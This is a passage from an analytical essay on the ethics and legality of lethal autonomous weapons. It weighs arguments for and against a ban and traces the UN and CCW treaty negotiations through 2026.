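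ASIS International's *Are Robot Soldiers More Ethical than Humans?* (2008) describes one of Arkin's scenarios, in which a robot aircraft holds fire on a tank at the entrance to a cemetery where civilians have gathered, but later attacks another tank in a more remote place. ASIS International also cites a US Army finding that stressed, angry or grieving troops were more likely to say they had mistreated civilians.

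That finding is good evidence about soldiers, but not about how robots would perform. Arkin had tested only a prototype in simulation, and expected success "not soon and not easily", in narrow situations and alongside human soldiers. One of the main advantages he claimed also doesn't require autonomy, since the pilot of a remotely controlled drone is in no danger and can wait for certainty too. The case for restraint without fear therefore mostly supports taking soldiers out of danger, rather than taking people out of the decision to kill.

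Font concedes that robots would not rape, torture or deliberately harm civilians unless someone programmed them to. But she argues that some emotions are safeguards, and that killing is easier without them. She imagines a child carrying a weapon. An autonomous weapon might shoot the child, and the law might allow it, whereas a soldier might think of his own child and try to capture this one instead.

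Arkin measures robots by their compliance with humanitarian law, but in this example a robot could comply perfectly and still do something terrible. Heyns made the same point more generally when he argued that machines built to meet the legal minimum cannot rise above it, as soldiers can. The example doesn't prove that soldiers are kinder on average, since a frightened soldier might shoot the child at once, and an engineer might program a robot never to fire at anyone below a certain height.

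Font weakens her reply by saying that humans are fallible and these machines are not. Earlier in the article she calls error intrinsic to such systems, and in the conclusion she says a significant probability of error is guaranteed. She may only mean that a machine never wavers in its mission. Read literally, though, the remark concedes more than Arkin claims, since he says robots will never be perfectly ethical. Her legal argument depends on the machines being fallible, so she would do better to drop this remark.

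### The argument that better technology could not defeat

Much of Font's case rests on what machines can't do. She says that their capacity for qualitative judgement "is and will be" very limited, but gives no reason why it must stay that way. Arkin sees no fundamental scientific barrier. When discussing proportionality, Font herself leaves the question open, and she concludes only that these weapons should be illegal if they cannot comply with the law. Better software or a change in the rules on liability could defeat that argument.

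Font and Arkin are closer on this point than they seem. Arkin supported Heyns's call for a moratorium until the technology meets international standards, and later wrote that he was not averse to a ban if the aim of reducing civilian deaths proved unattainable. Font's doubts about today's systems justify keeping them off the battlefield until someone shows that they work, but a permanent ban needs a reason that would still hold if they did work.

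The dignity argument concerns how the decision to kill is made, so it would hold even if the machine never made an error. Font touches on it when she asks whether people should accept a system deciding on an action that will kill, and in the interview she insists that a human must be behind every such decision. Human Rights Watch develops the idea, arguing that a killing respects human dignity only if whoever decides on it can grasp what a life is worth and what its loss means. A machine can't do this, and it reduces the person to data points. Heyns points out that the argument applies to enemy soldiers as well as civilians.

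Font's argument faces the difficulty that ordinary weapons also kill without much regard for the individual. An artillery crew rarely knows who is under the shell. A defender can reply that the crew or its commander at least chose to strike that place at that moment, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know whom it will strike, or when. This difference is real, but it may matter little to the victim. Nor does a human decision guarantee respect. The officers who spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender met Font's demand literally but did very little to fulfil its purpose.

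The harder problem is that a ban could mean more civilian deaths. If Arkin turned out to be right and autonomous weapons killed half as many civilians as soldiers do, anyone who still wanted a ban on grounds of dignity would have to accept the additional deaths. Arkin thinks there might then be a moral duty to use the machines. Human Rights Watch replies, correctly, that error-free weapons are extremely unlikely, but the weapons would only have to kill fewer civilians than soldiers do for the choice to arise. Font doesn't say what she would do in that case. People will disagree about whether keeping the decision human is worth the additional deaths, and no test of the weapons could settle it.

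### Whether wars become easier to start

Font's political argument is that governments hesitate to go to war partly because voters dislike seeing their soldiers come home dead. If robots do the fighting, fewer soldiers die, and politicians have less reason to look for a peaceful solution. She also calls such wars "low-cost" in a moral sense, because they treat the lives of a country's own soldiers as worth more than those of foreign civilians.

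The usual reply is that this would count against anything that protects soldiers, including body armour. Heyns answers that reducing the risk to one side differs from removing it, which turns the fighting into one-sided killing. He adds that the alternative to sending robots is often to use no force at all. Using robots might therefore lead to more wars, and more deaths in total, even if each war killed fewer people.

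This argument has some merit. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days over Kosovo without losing anyone in combat, and its members probably would not have accepted a ground invasion with heavy losses. But NATO used piloted aircraft, and Font's description of soldiers who make war in shifts and go home to check their children's homework fits the operators of remotely controlled drones. The argument is therefore mainly about distance, though autonomy adds to the effect by reducing the number of operators a state needs. The effect should also be weaker when both sides are well armed. Russia and Ukraine have lost enormous numbers of soldiers despite their heavy use of drones.

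### Policing and protest

Font's legal analysis concerns war, though she briefly considers robots that interrogate or torture suspects. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, in their joint report, extend the case to policing. Police may use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life, whereas a soldier in war may shoot an enemy fighter without first trying anything else.

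A police officer can talk to an armed person and calm them down, but Human Rights Watch thinks a machine is unlikely to be able to do this. People may also behave differently in front of a robot, and the robot may mistake their fear for a threat. At a demonstration, peaceful protesters may wear helmets or gas masks, or carry mock weapons. The report also describes a researcher who tested an AI model of the sort such a weapon might use. The model would have used force against a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair because it predicted that wheelchairs would move forwards, and additional data increased its confidence.

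Arkin's point about self-preservation has a different effect in policing, because officers may shoot to save their own lives. A robot has no life to save, so it would have fewer lawful occasions to fire. A well-designed police robot could therefore be more restrained than an officer. But an abusive government could design it otherwise, and even the threat of such machines might keep people from protesting. In 2020 the UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, said that police must never use fully autonomous lethal weapons at demonstrations.

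## The case for a binding treaty: Joaquín Rodríguez Álvarez's proposal and the UN talks

Font wants a treaty against weapons she considers largely illegal already, but she says little about its terms. Joaquín Rodríguez Álvarez is more specific in his 2022 article on the Stop Killer Robots campaign, which calls for a binding international ban on the development, research and use of autonomous weapons. He also wants to ban algorithms that are "not 100% reliable" from all weapons.

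Rodríguez Álvarez shares most of his reasons with Font or Brunet, but he adds one about training data. A face recognition program may fail on women of African descent because its engineers left them out of the examples, which he blames on racism and patriarchy in the engineers' society. He also worries that a clash between autonomous weapons might escalate before anyone could stop it, because submarines can be too deep for radio contact and hypersonic missiles too fast for a person to direct.

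### Reliability and research

No weapon could meet the reliability condition. If a program passes *n* independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. At that confidence level, 3,000 flawless trials would show a rate below one in 1,000, but no number of trials could show a rate of zero. The result also holds only for conditions like those of the trials. Read literally, the clause would ban software from every weapon, including the Patriot and the guidance system of an ordinary anti-ship missile. A treaty could instead ban weapons whose effects the user cannot adequately predict, a test some weapons would pass.

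The ban on research goes further than the campaign's founding demand, which covered only development, production and use. The treaties on biological and chemical weapons don't ban research as such either, partly because states need to study these weapons to defend themselves.

Research on autonomy would be even harder to police, because much of it has nothing to do with weapons. A program that lets a drone recognise and follow a person is as useful to a mountain rescue team as to an army. Banning all such research would stop both uses, while banning only research intended for weapons would require inspectors to establish what the researchers intended. The most workable version is probably a promise by governments not to fund autonomy research for weapons, since public budgets and contracts can be checked, although this would miss secret programmes.

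### Whether rules amount to acceptance

When Rodríguez Álvarez wrote, the Geneva talks had been stuck for almost two years, and he blamed the United States, Russia and China. He feared that states would be tempted to settle for tactical and operational rules for using autonomous weapons, which would amount to accepting that the weapons exist.

The history of cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, gives him some support. More than 100 states agreed to ban them in 2008. Three years later, within the CCW, the United States and other large producers backed a weaker agreement that would have banned only models made before 1980. It failed after some 50 states opposed it because it would have given newer models legal cover. Rules on landmines, however, came before a ban and did not prevent it. CCW members tightened those rules in 1996, campaigners found them inadequate, and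 a separate treaty banned anti-personnel mines the following year.

Most governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons now favour a "two-tier approach", which bans some of them and regulates the rest. The best-known version is the one the ICRC published in May 2021. It has three parts:

- A ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.
- A ban on autonomous weapons that target people.
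- Limits on all others. They could attack only objects that are military by nature, for a limited time, over a limited area and on a limited scale, and only where there are no civilians. A person would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off.

Under these rules, a sentry gun that fires at people by itself would be illegal, but a warship could keep a defence system that shoots down incoming missiles. Rodríguez Álvarez's warning applies only to the third part, the limits, which the ICRC would never accept without the two bans. The risk is that negotiators will keep only the limits.

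His own article also gives a reason for the third part. He says autonomous weapons cannot guarantee compliance with humanitarian law now or in the foreseeable future, "except, perhaps, in some narrowly stipulated circumstances". If such circumstances exist, a treaty has to stipulate them, which means writing rules for use. A total ban avoids the need for such rules only if its definition of autonomous weapons excludes missile defences. The centre excludes them by calling them "automatic", but this also excludes the sentry gun.

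The centre and Stop Killer Robots agree that the treaty must be binding, that machines must not decide to kill people, and that every use of force needs meaningful human control, meaning that a person has enough information, time and authority to judge it. But the coalition would regulate autonomous weapons that people can control and that do not target people, whereas Rodríguez Álvarez in 2022 wanted to ban these too, along with the research behind them.

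It is unclear whether the centre has changed its position since. The coalition counts the centre's 2025 treaty report among its own achievements, so the disagreement has not hurt their cooperation. But they could work together on a binding treaty whichever position the centre now holds, so their cooperation does not mean that Rodríguez Álvarez has withdrawn his warning.

### The General Assembly votes

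The CCW has 128 parties, and its consensus rule lets any one of them block a decision. Supporters of a treaty therefore also took the matter to the UN General Assembly, where 193 states have one vote each and none has a veto. According to Stop Killer Robots, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the ICRC jointly called for new international law in October 2023. Guterres wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026.

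The Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons that December and asked Guterres to collect states' views. The vote was 152 in favour and four against, with 11 abstentions, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. Computer Weekly reports that Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia had voted no in committee. China, Israel and Iran were among those that abstained.

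A second resolution passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to three, with 15 abstentions. Human Rights Watch (2024) saw it as a new forum for the subject, and it opened talks in New York to all states for the first time (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024). The third passed on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to six, with seven abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). It asked the CCW to finish the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations" (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). The United States had voted for the first two resolutions but opposed this one. Stop Killer Robots counts 163 states in favour of the 2026 resolution (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

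These majorities are large, but the first three resolutions called only for opinions from governments, meetings and preparatory work. Far fewer states, about 100, have backed negotiations on binding rules.

### From the September text to the November conference

In Geneva, a CCW expert group finally agreed on a text on 5 September 2026. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes it as a definition accepted by nearly 130 countries and a first step towards treaty talks. In *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas* ("Killer robots without red lines"), Morales (2026) reported for the Spanish newspaper *Público* that the text defined the weapons but diluted control over them. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, also calls the text heavily watered down and says that both countries had gradually weakened it. Løvold works for Lex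 International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. Still, the definition was useful because opponents could no longer say that a treaty's subject was unclear.

The CCW's review conference, held about every five years, was the obvious place to start negotiations based on this text. It met from 16 to 20 November. Before it began, 50 states led by Ireland, including France, Germany and Italy, proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft treaty by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *The Guardian*. Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, reports that Guterres asked the conference for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

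Løvold describes how the majority lost over the last two days of the talks. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had clear majority support early in the week. By Thursday evening its main provisions were in square brackets, which diplomats put around words they have not agreed on, and "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". During Friday night the majority gave up the word "protocol" in stages, and with it the promise of a binding result. At about two in the morning the text still referred to negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and by half past three both were gone.

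States at the conference agreed to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that "may not carry any legal obligations", according to *The Guardian*, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). They have until 2028 to do so, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Some officials defended the result. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the meeting, called it a significant step forward in a statement reproduced by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a glass half full or half empty. States have now committed themselves to drafting something, and nothing in the wording rules out a binding protocol, but Russia or the United States can veto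 one in 2028 as easily as in 2026. Rodríguez Álvarez's fear of rules without a ban looks better founded than it did in 2022, since the majority finally accepted a text that no longer mentions prohibitions.

### Why some governments refuse

The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules. The American government would largely leave each state to impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law. Its diplomats have also argued for years, as Arkin does, that autonomy can make attacks more precise and spare civilians. Russia says existing law is enough. Britain has said the same in the past and did not sign the Irish-led proposal.

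If existing law already requires a person to control each attack, these governments should lose very little by writing that requirement down. Their resistance suggests that they think the law permits more than the majority thinks it does, or that they expect to want more freedom later. ABC News gives the simpler explanation that Russia and the United States want a freer hand to develop the weapons.

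A better objection is that a state can't tell whether its rivals are complying, because a change of software makes a drone like the Harop autonomous. A state that gave up the capability could be at a disadvantage in a war. This is a serious problem for a ban on possession, but less so for a ban on use, because investigators can sometimes recover the evidence, as the Ukrainians did from the drone wreckage in Zaporizhzhia.

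### Spain and the European Defence Fund

Spain voted for the Assembly's resolutions in 2023 and 2024, and in 2025 it said it was ready to move towards negotiating a treaty. But it wants a much narrower ban than the centre does. In a 2022 paper, Spain and six other European states proposed to outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate other autonomous weapons. Hardly any army would want a weapon outside its chain of command, so signatories to such a ban would give up almost nothing. The ban might well not cover a drone that picks its own human targets after an officer launches it.

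In the interview with Xarxanet, Font also criticises European governments, saying that the European Union has given defence its own budget chapter for the first time, with one line to subsidise arms purchases and another to help companies develop military technology. The second line is the European Defence Fund, which has almost eight billion euros for research and development from 2021 to 2027. The subsidies for joint purchases come from a separate and much smaller programme.

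She doesn't mention that the fund's regulation denies money to the development of lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over the choice of targets and the decision to attack in strikes against humans. The regulation makes an exception for early warning systems and defensive countermeasures.

The EU does not simply subsidise killer robots, but its exclusion has large gaps. The most important comes from the word "possibility". The Harop offers the possibility of human control in one of its two modes, so a company could presumably get money to develop a similar drone. In Brunet's terms, the rule permits constructive autonomy as long as the weapon also has a supervised mode, and it leaves autonomy of use to whichever army buys the weapon. The rule also doesn't cover weapons aimed at vehicles or ships, even with people inside, unless lawyers count attacks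 on them as strikes against humans. Font's criticism would be stronger if she attacked these gaps.

### A treaty without the military powers

Font doesn't expect the countries that produce military technology to agree. She looks instead to those that only buy it, "not the poorest, but the intermediate ones", to repeat what they did with the 2017 nuclear weapons ban. The failure in Geneva makes this approach more important. Løvold concludes that states will have to pursue a treaty elsewhere, and some civil society groups were already calling for a new process before the conference ended.

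The General Assembly can convene treaty negotiations that take decisions by vote. In December 2016 it voted to hold such a conference on a nuclear weapons ban, and in July 2017 the conference adopted the treaty by 122 votes to one. The Assembly can also adopt a text that failed to win consensus elsewhere. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference that required consensus, and within a week the Assembly adopted it with 154 votes.

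Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons probably have enough votes. A two-thirds majority counts only the states that vote yes or no, so 100 votes in favour would be enough if no more than 50 states voted against. They also have experienced leaders. Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Mexico, which had helped lead the push for the nuclear ban, led the push for binding negotiations in Geneva with Belgium, New Zealand and Panama.

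Font's division between producers and buyers no longer quite matches governments' positions. She says no industrialised country developing the technology wants limits, and counts all Western ones as opponents. Yet France, Germany and Italy, which have important arms industries, all signed the Irish-led proposal. Their support might make the treaty stronger than the nuclear ban, which no Western military power supports. But they risk little by asking for negotiations inside the CCW, where Russia can block them, and it is uncertain whether they would follow the others into a process without the United States.

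The obvious objection is that a treaty binds only the states that join it. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no warheads have been dismantled under it. A ban on autonomous weapons without the United States, Russia, Israel and China might likewise bind mainly countries that had no such weapons.

In reply, campaigners cite the landmine and cluster munition treaties, which changed the behaviour of some countries that never joined. The United States did not join the landmine treaty but largely followed it for years. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013. The last American manufacturer of cluster munitions stopped making them in 2016, although American law allowed it to continue.

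That influence was weakest when states felt threatened. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since 2022. The United States supplied Ukraine with cluster munitions and later with anti-personnel mines. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian attack.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would be harder to uphold than the ban on anti-personnel mines. Most armies could do without mines, at least in peacetime, but many commanders expect autonomy to decide battles, especially where jamming cuts the link to the operator. The parts are also ordinary civilian electronics, so campaigners would have no specialised manufacturer to shame into stopping. Even if only willing states joined, a treaty could still keep their public money, universities and arms companies out of autonomous weapons work. If France, Germany and Italy joined,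 it would cover a considerable part of the world's arms industry.
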